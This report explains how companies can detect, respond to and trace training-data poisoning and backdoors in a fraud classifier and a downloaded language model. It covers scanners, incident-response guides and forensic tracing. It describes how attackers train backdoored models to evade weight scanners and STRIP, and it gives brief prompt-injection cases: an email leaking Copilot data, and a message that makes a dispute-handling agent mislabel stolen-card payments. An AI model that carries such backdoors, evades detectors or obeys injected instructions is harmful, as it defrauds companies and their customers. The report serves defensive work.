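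Attackers can also adapt to a published scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that more training could make a backdoor respond only to the exact trigger, which would remove the advantage of imprecise triggers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a scanner that reads a fine-tuned language model's weights without running the model, and needs no collection of backdoored models. On two small models, it ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then trained eight models to evade it. The trigger still ranked first somewhere in each model's weights, but the scanner's rule for combining results from different places no longer picked it out. Khilar does not claim to have fixed this failure.

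### What does a clean scan entitle a buyer to conclude?

A clean result from Microsoft's scanner means that it found no short, fixed trigger with a fixed output, so the buyer can't conclude that the model has no backdoor. If the model were similar in size to the test models and had a backdoor like theirs, the scanner would find it about 88% of the time.

How reassuring a clean scan is depends on what the buyer believed beforehand. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model has a backdoor (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one). If every possible backdoor were of the fixed type, a clean scan would reduce the chance to about 1 in 8,200. If half of them were of types the scanner can't find, it would fall only to about 1 in 1,800. An attacker who has read the paper would choose one of those types, so a clean scan barely lowers the chance of a backdoor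 from such an attacker.

A positive result also needs checking. If the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, only about one in 12 flagged models would have a planted backdoor, even if the scanner caught 88% of backdoors of every type. Checking is easier for the insurer than for the payments firm with its thousands of flagged rows, because the insurer has one model and one candidate phrase. It can try the phrase on a few hundred ordinary letters in an afternoon.

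Reese and colleagues report that testing models from public repositories with TrojAI's detectors hasn't revealed any coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This is some evidence that crude backdoors are rare in published models, but much weaker evidence about large language models, where the detectors perform worst.

The insurer should still scan its model, since running a scanner costs far less than training a replacement. It should scan the downloaded version before fine-tuning, in case fine-tuning makes the leaked examples harder to recover, and again afterwards, in case its own letters contained poison. It should also ask any vendor selling a scan which types of trigger the tool can find, how large the test models were, and how many clean models the tool wrongly flagged.

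## What can a company install today, and what would its security staff see?

A company can install free software that checks the format of its data, lists doubtful labels or searches a training set for backdoor examples. No single product covers all four tasks of a defence, and engineers have to do extra work before any of these tools can alert the security staff. At the payments firm, the most useful alarm would probably be one the engineers wrote themselves, such as a weekly count of disputes at each merchant.

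### The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

The best-known free toolkit is the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a Python library that IBM created. According to IBM's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.19*, the Linux Foundation's AI group now hosts ART, which covers poisoning as well as attacks that fool, copy or extract information from a finished model. It includes activation clustering and spectral signatures, so engineers don't have to build either from a research paper. ART's documentation also lists a separate module for defending a model against poisoning. That module includes a version of Neural Cleanse, which searches a finished classifier for triggers.

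ART can also help repair a model. *ART 0.7.0*, released about six years ago, added a method that retrains the model after activation clustering finds suspicious examples.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures, which ART uses to detect poisoning, need a neural network's internal layers, so they don't work on models built from decision trees. An engineer at the payments firm could reasonably assume that they do. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* says that version 1.0 extended the library from images to other data, including tables, partly to help businesses. InfoQ's *Understanding ML Model Poisoning* adds that ART supports XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, all of which build such models.

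ART has another detector that doesn't need those layers. It groups the training data by source, trains the model with and without each group, and checks which version does better on trusted test data. This could suit a firm that knows where every row came from, but testing 50,000 merchants separately would take 50,000 training runs, or almost a year at ten minutes each. The firm would have to use larger groups, and a targeted attack might hardly change the accuracy the detector measures.

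Development of ART seems to have slowed. Version 1.20.1 was the newest in September 2025 and still was in June 2026, according to the release tracker releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. Independent researchers have tested ART's two main methods, with the mixed results described earlier. InfoQ recommends ART as a starting point but calls it mainly a research tool, which may lack the support and robustness that a large company needs.

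### Data checks, file scanners and commercial products

TensorFlow Data Validation and Great Expectations are better suited to everyday use. Both check tables against rules that engineers set, and a training program can stop if a check fails. They were built to catch ordinary data faults, so they miss the same problems as any other format or distribution check.

Cleanlab is a free library that finds likely label errors. It needs only a model's predicted probabilities, so it works with decision trees as well as neural networks. The payments firm could run it before each Monday's retraining, but it has the same weaknesses as other label-error tools.

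BackdoorBench is a collection of attacks and defences, mostly for image classifiers, that researchers use to compare methods under the same conditions. A company could use it to test a defence against a known attack, but it isn't designed to monitor the company's own training data.

Model-file scanners are the tools that buyers are most likely to misunderstand. ModelScan, a free example, checks a model file for instructions that could run harmful code, without loading the file. Some formats, such as Python's pickle, can run commands on the computer that loads the file, and MITRE (2026) records that criminals have used this against real targets. MITRE also warns that attackers sometimes damage a file so that a scanner can't read it but the malicious code still runs.

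A backdoor learned from poisoned data consists of ordinary numbers in the model's weights rather than such instructions, so most file scanners can't find it. If the insurer scans its downloaded language model with ModelScan and gets a clean result, the file is probably safe to open, but the model could still approve every claim that contains a trigger.

Cloud companies sell monitoring as part of their machine learning platforms. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, points customers to SageMaker Model Monitor, which compares the data a model receives with a baseline and can track the model's accuracy. The baseline normally comes from the training data, so any poison already in that data looks normal. To measure accuracy, the tool needs correct labels from the customer, but at the payments firm some of the labels come from the attacker.

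InfoQ advises companies that need production-level protection to consult a specialist AI security firm, but offers no test results showing that these firms detect poisoning better. A buyer should ask the vendor for results from tests in which poison was planted in data like the buyer's own. The buyer should also ask which of the four tasks the product performs, because a vendor can truthfully advertise "AI security" for a product that only scans files or blocks hostile prompts.

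| Software | Keep bad data out | Find poisoned rows | Find a backdoor in a model | Repair the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Data Validation, Great Expectations | Malformed data | Only if totals change | No | No |
| Cleanlab | No | Scattered wrong labels | No | No |
| ART | No | Mainly plentiful poison, using a neural network | Some triggers in classifiers | Can retrain after detection |
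| BackdoorBench | No | For research | For research | For research |
| ModelScan | No | No | No | No |
| SageMaker Model Monitor | No | Only if totals change | No | No |
| DVC, lakeFS | No | No | No | Can restore an earlier table |

ModelScan's row is empty because malicious code is a different problem, and the tool may be very good at finding it.

### What security staff receive now

Security staff do much of their monitoring through a security information and event management system, or SIEM. This is a central database of events from a company's computers, with rules that raise an alert when something looks wrong. SANS, a security training organisation, divides the process into five stages: collect, aggregate, store, alert and analyse.

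For example, a computer records that a new program has started and sends the record to the SIEM. A rule in the SIEM checks the record against known signs of malware and alerts an analyst if it matches. The analyst can then search the SIEM for what the user did beforehand.

Training systems rarely fit neatly into this process. Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote in 2020 that machine learning environments were "illegible" to security analysts. They recommended that engineers decide which activities could do the most damage, record them, and send the records to the SIEM. They also recommended that engineers carry out the attacks they fear and check that the resulting records can be traced back to each attack.

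Analysts need detection rules as well as logs. Many write them in Sigma, a format that lets one company use another's rules. SANS says that a Sigma rule needs only a title, a log source and the pattern to detect. The payments firm could write a rule for its training table in a few minutes, but it would first have to create the log, because no standard product records which disputes changed training labels.

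Companies have few ready-made detection rules to use. IBM's *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* found a lack of public rules for detecting misuse of the platforms on which companies train and manage models. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* studied attacks that poison models on Microsoft's Azure ML and Amazon's SageMaker, and IBM's *Becoming the Trainer* (2025) announced new detection rules for both platforms. These rules should help against an intruder who has broken into the platform, but not against a customer who poisons the training data by disputing an honest purchase, because that customer never accesses the platform.

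Other public detection rules for AI have even less to do with training data. For example, detection.fyi, a site that collects such rules, has alerts for a language model server that accepts outside connections and for an AI tool that creates new programs.

CyberDefenders' *What Is MLSecOps?*, a guide from a security training company, describes almost exactly the payments firm's problem. An attacker feeds mislabelled transactions to a fraud model that retrains every night, and the attack produces "no alert in the SIEM". Vectra AI, which sells threat detection, also acknowledges that a security team can see only half the problem. Roughly, the team can monitor who has permission to change the data, but not whether the data is true.

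### What MITRE ATLAS offers

ATLAS gives engineers and security staff a common vocabulary for these attacks. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional attacks, and groups attackers' methods (techniques) by goal (tactics). It also lists countermeasures and describes past cases. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* counted about 101 techniques and 16 tactics in the May 2026 release.

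Each technique has a maturity rating, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines. "Feasible" means that it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "Realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. These are the ratings for the main poisoning entries in the July 2026 release:

| Entry | Rating |
|---|---|
| Training Data Poisoning | Realized |
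| Erode Dataset Integrity | Demonstrated |
| Poison AI Model | Demonstrated |
| Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Datasets | Demonstrated |
| Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models | Realized |

The "Realized" rating for training data appears to be based on two incidents, Tay and the VirusTotal files, and both are doubtful. The entry on published models has the same rating, but it also covers files that contain malicious code, so the rating doesn't prove that anyone has released a model with a learned backdoor.

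MITRE revised the training data entry on 31 July 2026. It now mentions attackers who manipulate "feedback and data-collection processes", a phrase that fits false disputes well. The payments firm's engineers could show this entry to the security team as evidence that poisoning doesn't require a break-in.

The entry describes the attack but doesn't explain how to detect it in a company's logs. ATT&CK offers much more guidance on detection. Its October 2026 release contains 703 detection strategies and 1,770 analytics for attacks on company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Some of these would help catch an intruder before they reach the training table.

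MITRE's D3FEND, a catalogue of defences, has a nearly empty page for training data poisoning. D3FEND links attacks to defences through the "artifacts" that an attack affects, such as files and accounts, and it lists no artifacts for data poisoning yet.

ATLAS does recommend some general countermeasures: cleaning training data (repeatedly if the model keeps learning), testing models for backdoor triggers, and keeping a complete record of changes to each dataset. But its logging advice covers the inputs and outputs of models in use and the actions of AI agents, so a company could follow it fully without logging any training runs.

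MITRE is also developing software that imitates attacks so that companies can practise their response. The first scenarios included prompt injection against company chatbots (MITRE, 2026). For now, the payments firm would probably have to design its own poisoning exercise.

### Alerts the payments firm could write

The firm could start by recording four kinds of event:

| Event | What to record | When to raise an alert |
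|---|---|---|
| Someone changes the training table | The account, the rows and the time | The change didn't come from an approved program |
| Labels shift at one source | Disputes by merchant and by group of linked accounts | A merchant has far more disputes than usual |
| A model retrains | The version of the table and who started the run | The run is unscheduled or uses an unrecorded table |
| A new model takes a fixed test | Its decisions and the previous model's | Many decisions change at one merchant |

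The amount of data isn't a serious obstacle. A million payments a week is about 143,000 a day, or fewer than two a second on average. The firm could log every new training row but would only need to send its security staff totals and exceptions.

False alarms are a bigger concern, but counting disputes by merchant keeps them manageable. If the firm has 50,000 merchants of equal size, each takes about 20 payments a week and, at one dispute per 1,000 payments, averages about one dispute a year. Suppose the firm raises an alert whenever a merchant gets three disputes in a week. If disputes were independent, chance alone would trigger an alert about once every 15 weeks across all the merchants.

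Criminals often use many stolen cards at the same shop, so disputes aren't independent and the rule would produce more alerts than this. Large merchants would need a higher threshold. But most of the extra alerts would reveal real fraud or a dishonest merchant, which the firm wants to know about anyway, so this rule is easier to justify than a specialist poisoning detector.

An attacker who knew the rule could avoid triggering it by filing only two false disputes a week, so the firm should also count disputes over longer periods. After 20 weeks the attacker would have filed 40 disputes at a merchant that would normally have none or one in that time.

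For a fixed test, InfoQ recommends "golden datasets" of verified examples and "canary samples", specially designed inputs with known answers. If the firm tests each new model on 2,000 verified payments, the test can cover at most 4% of its merchants, and probably not the rival's shop. Including five payments from each merchant would require 250,000 payments, too many to verify by hand.

The firm doesn't need to verify them all. It can run last week's model and this week's on the same 250,000 payments and look for merchants where the decisions have changed. If the old model approved all five of a shop's payments and the new one blocks four of them, someone should find out why before the new model goes live. This comparison would miss an attack that changed the model very gradually, so the firm should also compare the new model with one from several months ago. Both comparisons would miss a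 backdoor unless one of the payments contained the trigger.

SANS places detection rules on a scale from static to statistical to behavioural. A list of known bad e-mail addresses is static and quick to write. The dispute count is statistical. A behavioural rule might look for accounts that opened in the same week, bought from the same shop and then disputed every purchase. Behavioural rules take the most work, but they produce the fewest false alarms and catch more advanced attackers. The rule in this example would combine the engineers' knowledge of the labels with the security team's ability to link accounts.

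### Can the firm catch a trigger when someone uses it?

A company that can't find a backdoor in its model can try to block the inputs that activate it. STRIP, a method that researchers published in 2019, does this for image classifiers:

1. Take the incoming picture and blend it with many clean pictures, one at a time.
2. Run the model on every blend and record how confident it is.
3. Calculate the entropy, or uncertainty, of each answer and take the average.
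4. Reject the original picture if the average is unusually low.

Blending normally makes a model's predictions less certain. The model might give four classes probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, for an entropy of about 1.85 bits. But a strong trigger in the picture often survives blending, and the model still gives the attacker's class a probability of 99%. If the other 1% goes to a single class, the entropy is only about 0.08 bits.

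STRIP needs no training data beyond some clean pictures, and a company can use it without knowing the trigger. ART includes a version of it. But with 100 blends, the model has to run 100 extra times for every input.

STRIP also depends on the trigger working on almost any picture. A backdoor that turns only stop signs into speed-limit signs may stop working once the stop sign is blended with another picture, so the entropy looks normal. Blending can also destroy a trigger that is faint or tints the whole picture. An attacker who expects STRIP can train the model to be less confident on blended triggers.

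For the payments firm, the false alarms alone would be a serious problem. Users of STRIP set its threshold by choosing what share of clean inputs they are willing to reject. At 1%, STRIP would stop about 10,000 of the firm's honest payments a week, while the firm's fraud model would wrongly block about 1,000 if it performs like Stripe's. The firm could ask for an extra identity check instead of refusing these payments, but that would still annoy many customers.

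STRIP probably wouldn't work on payments. Two pictures can be averaged into a recognisable mixture, but two countries or two types of merchant can't be averaged. The firm could swap some features between payments instead, but that might break up a trigger that depends on a combination of features. Since about 999 in 1,000 payments are genuine, a mixture of two payments will also usually look genuine. The model would be confident about nearly every mixture, so the low entropy of a triggered payment wouldn't stand out.

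### Who would get the alarm?

The table shows what would happen in three attacks if the payments firm had installed Great Expectations, Cleanlab and ModelScan and written the four alerts.

| Attack | Installed tools | The firm's own alerts | Who should receive the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder edits labels in the training table | Probably nothing | An unapproved change to the table | Security staff |
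| A rival files dozens of false disputes against one shop | Probably nothing | A rise in disputes, then changed decisions in the fixed test | Engineers and security staff together |
| A fraudster plants a backdoor through real purchases | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Nobody |

The installed tools detect these attacks poorly because the attacks produce valid rows and no malicious code. Cleanlab might flag some of the intruder's changes if they were scattered, but it would list them among the firm's many ordinary errors.

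In the second attack, an alert that merchant 31,207 has exceeded its dispute threshold would mean little to a security analyst. SANS warns that even a technically correct alert can be useless if the analyst lacks the context to act on it. The alert should also list the accounts that filed the disputes, when those accounts were opened, and any cards, devices or addresses they share. The engineers can add whether the new model has started blocking the shop's other customers.

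If only the engineers get the alert, they may treat it as a wave of stolen cards and let the model learn from the disputes. Security staff working alone may close it because nobody has broken in. The firm should name one person who can delay Monday's release while both teams investigate.

In the third attack, cardholders would probably be the first to notice, when they found charges they hadn't made. Their disputes would reach the fraud investigators weeks later and look like ordinary missed fraud, with nothing to indicate that the model had learned to approve the charges.

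## What do incident-response guides tell a team to do when it suspects poisoning?

Incident response means confirming, containing, investigating and repairing a security breach. For a poisoned model, the guides tell a team to save the evidence, go back to a safe version, clean the data and retrain. The advice is sensible, but a team that has just discovered poisoning usually doesn't know which version is safe. The two most detailed guides are about language models and other generative AI, so the payments firm would have to adapt them to its fraud classifier.

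### What was missing in 2020

In their study for Microsoft, Siva Kumar and colleagues named four things that security staff had for ordinary software but lacked for machine learning. There has been some progress on each:

| Missing in 2020 | What exists in October 2026 | What a company with a poisoned model still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A public register of flaws, with severity scores | Entries for flaws in some AI products | Entries for private models |
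| Playbooks, or written procedures for an incident | General AI guides and a sample playbook for poisoned training data | Specific steps to follow after detection |
| A forensic method | Lists of evidence to keep | A routine way to get from the evidence to the cause |
| A way to patch a model | Advice to roll back, clean the data and retrain | A reliable test that the repaired model is safe |

The register, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each flaw a number, and a companion system scores the flaw's severity out of 10. An analyst who reads about an attack can then check whether the company uses the affected product. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security advice, gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that scored 9.3. An attacker could have used a specially written email to make the assistant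 leak private data. This is prompt injection, although the guide also files it under data poisoning.

A register is most useful for products that many companies share. If somebody found a backdoor in the insurer's downloaded language model, every other company using that model could learn about it from the register. A register wouldn't help the payments firm, because no other company uses its classifier.

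On patching, Siva Kumar and colleagues pointed out that Microsoft suspended Tay, but that not every system can be suspended. Suppose, as before, that the payments firm faces 1,000 frauds a week, worth $100 each, and its classifier catches 88% of them. If the firm switched the classifier off and approved everything, it would lose another $88,000 a week. The researchers also asked how to check that a repaired model performs as well as the old one without sharing its weakness.

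### What the guides say about training data

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) includes a sample playbook for detecting poisoned training data. It is in a format that security software can run, and it has two steps:

1. A program scans the training data for shifts in distribution and for odd labels.
2. A person reviews the scores, compares them with known patterns of poisoning and decides whether an attack is likely.

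The playbook ends there, with no instructions for a person who decides that an attack is likely. By contrast, the Coalition's playbook for attacks on an AI agent's memory tells the team to isolate the affected session, alert specialists, analyse the injected material, delete or relabel it, and retrain or reset the agent if necessary. The poisoning playbook also falls short of the Coalition's own framework, which recommends that every playbook cover containment, recovery and communication.

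The framework's general checklists partly make up for this. They tell teams to remove poisoned data, roll back to "secure versions" of the model, retrain from trusted baselines, and then try to reproduce the attack. But the Coalition limits its response plan to language models, systems that retrieve documents for them, and AI agents. Three of the framework's six sample playbooks deal with poisoned memory or poisoned retrieval data, so a team hurriedly searching the document for "poison" could easily follow instructions for the wrong attack.

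OWASP's guide, written for security staff with no deep knowledge of generative AI, is more specific about evidence. In a poisoning incident, the team needs to secure and evaluate the training data. The team also needs a snapshot of the model if the model learns continuously. Companies have to write their own checklist of other evidence they might need.

The US agency CISA has a playbook for cooperation between companies and government during AI incidents. Slides on NIST's website take their working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident from this playbook. The definition covers anything that unlawfully endangers "the confidentiality, integrity, or availability of the AI system", and the slides list data poisoning as an example. The payments firm's security staff could use this definition to treat false disputes as an incident because they damage the model's integrity, even though nobody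 has broken in.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy classifies attacks and isn't a response plan. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists incident response planning as one of six tasks once an AI system is in operation.

### Is it an attack or an accident?

Suppose a rival of one small shop files two false disputes a week against it, too few to trigger the payments firm's weekly alert. The shop takes about 20 payments a week, and each Monday the firm trains a new model on the previous 12 weeks of payments. In week 20, the firm's longer-term count reaches 40 disputes, and its engineers find that the current model blocks most of the shop's customers.

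The engineers can start by running an old model and the current one on the same payments. If both models approve the shop's older payments but block its recent ones, the payments have changed, perhaps because criminals have started using stolen cards there. If only the current model blocks the recent payments, it must have learned to do so in retraining. But a wave of honest disputes would give the same result, so the engineers still can't tell whether anyone caused the change deliberately.

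The Coalition for Secure AI lists drift monitoring, which looks for changes over time in a model's inputs and outputs, as a way to notice both data poisoning and ordinary drift, so an alert could mean either. A better clue, from OWASP, is whether the mistakes favour an attacker. Wrongly blocking one shop helps its competitors, so it is more suspicious than random mistakes at hundreds of shops, which help nobody in particular.

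*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker. Brennen works for In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. The sample leaves out attacks that nobody noticed or reported, but it is still a good reason not to assume that a failure is an attack.

Suppose the firm therefore first puts the chance of an attack at 5%. Its security staff find that most of the disputing accounts share a device. If this happens in 80% of attacks and 5% of honest waves of disputes (both figures are invented), the chance of an attack rises to about 46%. The firm would want more evidence, such as delivery records showing that the customers received their goods. It would have to estimate the real percentages from its own past cases, and none of the tools described earlier can make this judgement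 for it.

### Stop the retraining and copy the evidence

The firm can cancel next Monday's retraining before it settles the question. If the model's fraud detection rate falls by half a percentage point each week, waiting one week means missing five more frauds, which costs about $500. *LLM Data Poisoning Response*, a community playbook, also recommends that teams stop taking in new data. The firm can't stop taking payments, but it can store new rows in a separate table until somebody has checked them.

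The shop needs help immediately. The Coalition suggests temporary human review, so the firm could send the shop's blocked payments to an investigator. This is easy to arrange because the firm knows who the victim is. If it suspected a backdoor but hadn't found the trigger, it wouldn't know which payments to review.

Someone also needs the authority to take the model out of service. In the Coalition's example, an incident commander is accountable for that decision, an ML engineer carries it out and lawyers advise. OWASP has a "model governance lead" decide whether to roll the model back. Small companies are unlikely to have either role, and OWASP suggests that companies with fewer than 200 employees form a team of five to seven people, some of whom do this alongside their normal work.

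The Coalition tells teams to make forensic copies, including copies of the model's weights, before they contain an incident. The payments firm should copy:

- every weekly training table it still has, with the labels as they stood at the time
- every saved model, with the code and settings that produced it
- the disputes, with the accounts, devices and addresses behind them
- the log of label changes, and the model's decisions on the shop's payments

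The old labels are important because later disputes change them. Today's table doesn't show what a model learned three months ago.

Storage is cheap, since a million rows a week come to about 52 gigabytes a year if each row takes up one kilobyte. Privacy law may be a bigger obstacle, because the rows describe real people and the firm may have to justify keeping them. None of the software described earlier collects all this evidence. DVC or lakeFS would have preserved the tables if the firm had used them from the start, but neither can recreate a table that nobody saved.

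### Which model should the firm go back to?

These are some of the firm's choices in week 20, if a model gets worse by half a percentage point a week:

| Model from | Age | False disputes in its training data | Extra frauds missed each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 19 | 1 week | 24 | 5 |
| Week 12 | 8 weeks | 24 | 40 |
| Week 6 | 14 weeks | 12 | 70 |
| Week 0, before the attack | 20 weeks | 0 | 100 |

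A newer model catches more fraud but was trained on more false disputes. The firm could weigh these effects if it knew the numbers in the third column, but it doesn't know which disputes are false or when the first one arrived. The Coalition's checklist tells it to choose a secure version without explaining how to identify one. If the firm saves only its last eight models, each of them was trained on 24 false disputes.

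A team can test the saved models on the shop's payments and choose the newest one that treats the shop normally, but this test shows when the damage became visible, which can be long after the contamination began. If the models started blocking the shop's customers in week 9, the week 8 model would pass, even though it had already learned from 16 false disputes and may be too strict with payments that the test doesn't include.

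The firm can better estimate when the attack started by checking when any of the suspicious accounts first filed a dispute. If that was in week 1, the week 0 model looks safe. But the attacker may also have used accounts that share no device or address with the others, so the attack could have started earlier.

Neither approach works against a backdoor, because the firm doesn't know the trigger or which purchases planted it. To be sure the backdoor is gone, the firm would have to return to a model from before any outsider could influence the data, and it has no such model if it has always trained on customer data.

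Rollback works best against an intruder who edited the stored table, because a ledger of changes would show the date of the first edit. It can fail completely for the insurer, because if the language model it downloaded has a backdoor, all the earlier fine-tuned versions it could go back to probably have it too.

If the payments firm returns to the week 0 model, it still has to find and remove the false disputes before it retrains. It can then follow the Coalition's advice to try to reproduce the attack. The engineers could make a test copy of the data, add 40 false disputes against a different shop, spread over 20 weeks, and retrain with the new safeguards in place. If the model starts blocking that shop's customers, the firm hasn't fixed the weakness. This partly answers the question from 2020 about how to test a repaired model, but it works only for an attack that the firm already understands.

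### Which other models learned from the same data?

Security staff call the extent of the damage the blast radius. For ransomware, Siva Kumar and colleagues explain, they look for machines connected to the infected one and take them off the network. Poisoned rows spread differently, through copies of the data and through models that learn from other models. The payments firm could trace them like this:

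1. List every table that contains the suspicious rows, including copies sent to partners.
2. List every model that trained on any of those tables.
3. List every model that somebody fine-tuned from one of those models, and every table that contains their outputs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing new turns up.

In step 2, the team might find a second fraud classifier for another country. In steps 3 and 4, it might find a model that sets each merchant's fees partly by how many of its payments the fraud model blocks. The shop could then be paying higher fees because of the false disputes, and restoring an old fraud model wouldn't correct the fee model.

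The Coalition and OWASP both advise companies to keep an inventory of their datasets and models before anything goes wrong. An accurate inventory might let engineers find the affected datasets and models in an afternoon. Otherwise, they would have to read old training scripts and ask colleagues what they remember, and they could never be sure that they had found everything.

### Who should the firm tell?

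The firm should tell the shop first, since the shop has been losing customers. It should also tell the people whose payments it wrongly refused and the banks that handled the disputes. If the bad data had come from a supplier, the supplier's other customers would need a warning too.

Legal duties depend on the country, the industry and the harm. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, writes that two EU laws may already require companies to report some AI incidents. They are NIS2, which covers essential services, and DORA, which covers finance. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, discuss the EU AI Act's reporting duty and several public databases. The main options are these:

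| Where to report | Who reports | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, voluntarily | Harm, or near harm, involving an AI system |
| AVID and MITRE | Anyone, voluntarily | Weaknesses in AI systems and attacks on them |
| Authorities under NIS2 or DORA | Organisations that these laws cover | AI incidents that affect essential services, critical processes or computer systems |
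| Authorities under Article 73 of the AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents that cause harm |

A few hundred refused payments at one small shop probably wouldn't count as an incident under DORA, but a backdoor that let through millions of dollars in fraud might. The Coalition advises companies to ask a lawyer, because the US alone has separate rules for different industries and a breach notification law in every state.

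According to Pustozerova and colleagues, Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, while the EU has postponed Article 15. Neither article covers the payments firm's fraud detection. The duty to report under Article 73 also depends on harm, so a hospital that found a backdoor in a diagnostic model before anyone had used it wouldn't have to report it. Other hospitals with the same model might therefore never hear about it, and researchers who count attacks would miss it.

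### What would the September 2026 proposal change?

*Beyond Predictable Paths* proposes a list of what a company should record when somebody compromises an AI agent, a system that uses a language model and tools to pursue a goal. Two lead authors drew up the list with advice from 23 experts. The list includes the agent's messages, the data it read or changed, the tools it used, the person or agent that gave it the task, and how much the compromised agent did without human approval.

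The list has no entry for the data used to train the agent's own model. Its data provenance entry covers outside data that the agent consults while working. A company could complete the report without recording which training table or downloaded model version might be the source of a backdoor.

The proposal would help more when an agent writes the training data. Suppose the payments firm lets an agent read customers' messages and settle disputes. A fraudster uses prompt injection, hiding an instruction in a message that makes the agent mark stolen-card payments as genuine. Those wrong labels go into the training table and poison the data. A record of every change the agent made would give the firm the date of the first wrong label, so it could choose a model from before then.

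The company would also have to keep the records long enough. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, and warn that a slow attack may go unnoticed for longer. If the shop's rival had filed one false dispute a week instead of two, the firm's count would have taken 40 weeks to reach 40 disputes. By then, a firm that deleted each log after 26 weeks would have lost the logs from the first 14 weeks.

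Detailed reports create risks. An attacker might provoke an incident to make a company disclose confidential information, or design an attack so that nothing unusual appears in the report. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest using broad categories instead of written accounts, and releasing more detail to a court than to the public. They haven't decided which entries should be compulsory.

They point to European aviation as a precedent. It combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details, and avoids punishing the people who report. Similar protection for companies that find poisoning would probably increase reporting more than a more detailed form would.

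## Can the poisoned data be traced and its effect removed?

Researchers have traced a model's wrong answer back to nearly all the poisoned examples that caused it, but only in laboratory tests, most of which used large amounts of poisoned data. Removing the effect is harder. The most reliable repair is to retrain the model without the poisoned data, and even that can fail if the company has found only some of it.

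### Tracing one mistake back to its source

The detection tools described earlier search for poison without any information about its effect. A company that has noticed an attack can start from at least one input that the model got wrong. At the payments firm, that input could be an honest purchase that the model blocked at the small shop whose rival filed false disputes.

In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) describe what they believe is the first tool to trace a misclassification back to the poisoned data that caused it. The tool requires the model, all the training data, and the misclassified input with the model's wrong answer. It doesn't require information about the type of attack.

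A single poisoned example usually has little effect, so the tool looks for a group. If a model trains without some of the innocent data, the attack should work at least as well as before, because poison makes up more of what remains. If the model trains without the poison, the attack should fail. The tool uses this difference in five steps:

1. For every training example, calculate how the weights in the model's last layer would shift if the model had to unlearn that example. Unlearning here means giving every class the same probability, as if the model had no idea what the example showed.
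2. Use k-means to sort the examples into two groups, so that examples with similar effects on the weights end up together.
3. Make a copy of the model unlearn one group. Retraining would take too long, so the tool briefly fine-tunes the copy to give every class the same probability for that group and its normal answers for everything else.
4. Give the copy the input that the original model misclassified. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer, the group is innocent and the tool discards it.
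5. Split the remaining examples again, and stop when there is nothing more to discard. Whatever is left is the suspected poison.

In a test with a simple backdoor, the original model gave the attacker's answer a probability of about 91% (converted from the average error in the paper). The probability was about 98% in a copy that had unlearned a clean group of training data, and about 0.1% in a copy that had unlearned a poisoned group.

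The table shows some of the results, averaged over 1,000 misclassified inputs for each attack. Precision is the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, and recall is the share of the poisoned examples that the tool found.

| Attack | Training data | Precision | Recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, yellow square | 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 minutes |
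| Backdoor, yellow square | 1.3 million photographs (ImageNet) | 99.1% | 99.1% | 2.4 hours |
| Backdoor, pair of glasses | 762 photographs of faces | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 minutes |
| Clean-label, one target picture | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 minutes |
| Clean-label backdoor | 600,000 software files | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 minutes |

In the first test, 5,000 of the photographs were poisoned. The tool would flag about 4,970 photographs, and only about 25 of those would be clean.

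The poisoned examples that the tracing method missed did little damage. When Shan and colleagues repeated the glasses backdoor attack without them, its success rate fell by only 0.08% on average. Leaving out the same number of randomly chosen poisoned examples reduced the success rate by 1.02%.

Older detection tools did much worse on the harder attacks, even when the researchers used them after the attack. Spectral signatures had a precision of 43% on the glasses backdoor and 2% on the software files. Neural Cleanse found no trigger in either case.

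The researchers also attacked their own tool, for instance by adding decoy pictures to fill the gap between clean and poisoned data. They write that the best countermeasure lowered precision and recall by less than 4%, but one of their tables shows that 10,000 decoys cut precision from 99.8% to 94.1% on a dataset of faces. The decoys also cut the poisoning attack's success rate to 21%, so few attackers would find them worthwhile.

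### Would it work on the firm's disputes?

The test on software files is encouraging for the payments firm because each file was a list of 2,351 numbers, more like a row in a table than a picture. But the first and third steps won't work if the firm's classifier consists of decision trees. SANDLab's published code, *Traceback of Data Poisoning Attacks in Neural Networks*, supports only the simple backdoor on CIFAR-10, so it won't help the firm either.

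Tracing is also harder when poisoned rows are a tiny share of the data. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training data in the image backdoor tests, whereas the firm's current model in the earlier example has learned from 24 false disputes among 12 million rows. If each round discarded half the rows, the tool would need about 19 rounds to get down to 24, compared with an average of 3.2 for the simple backdoor on CIFAR-10. A wrong decision in any round could discard the poisoned rows from the search.

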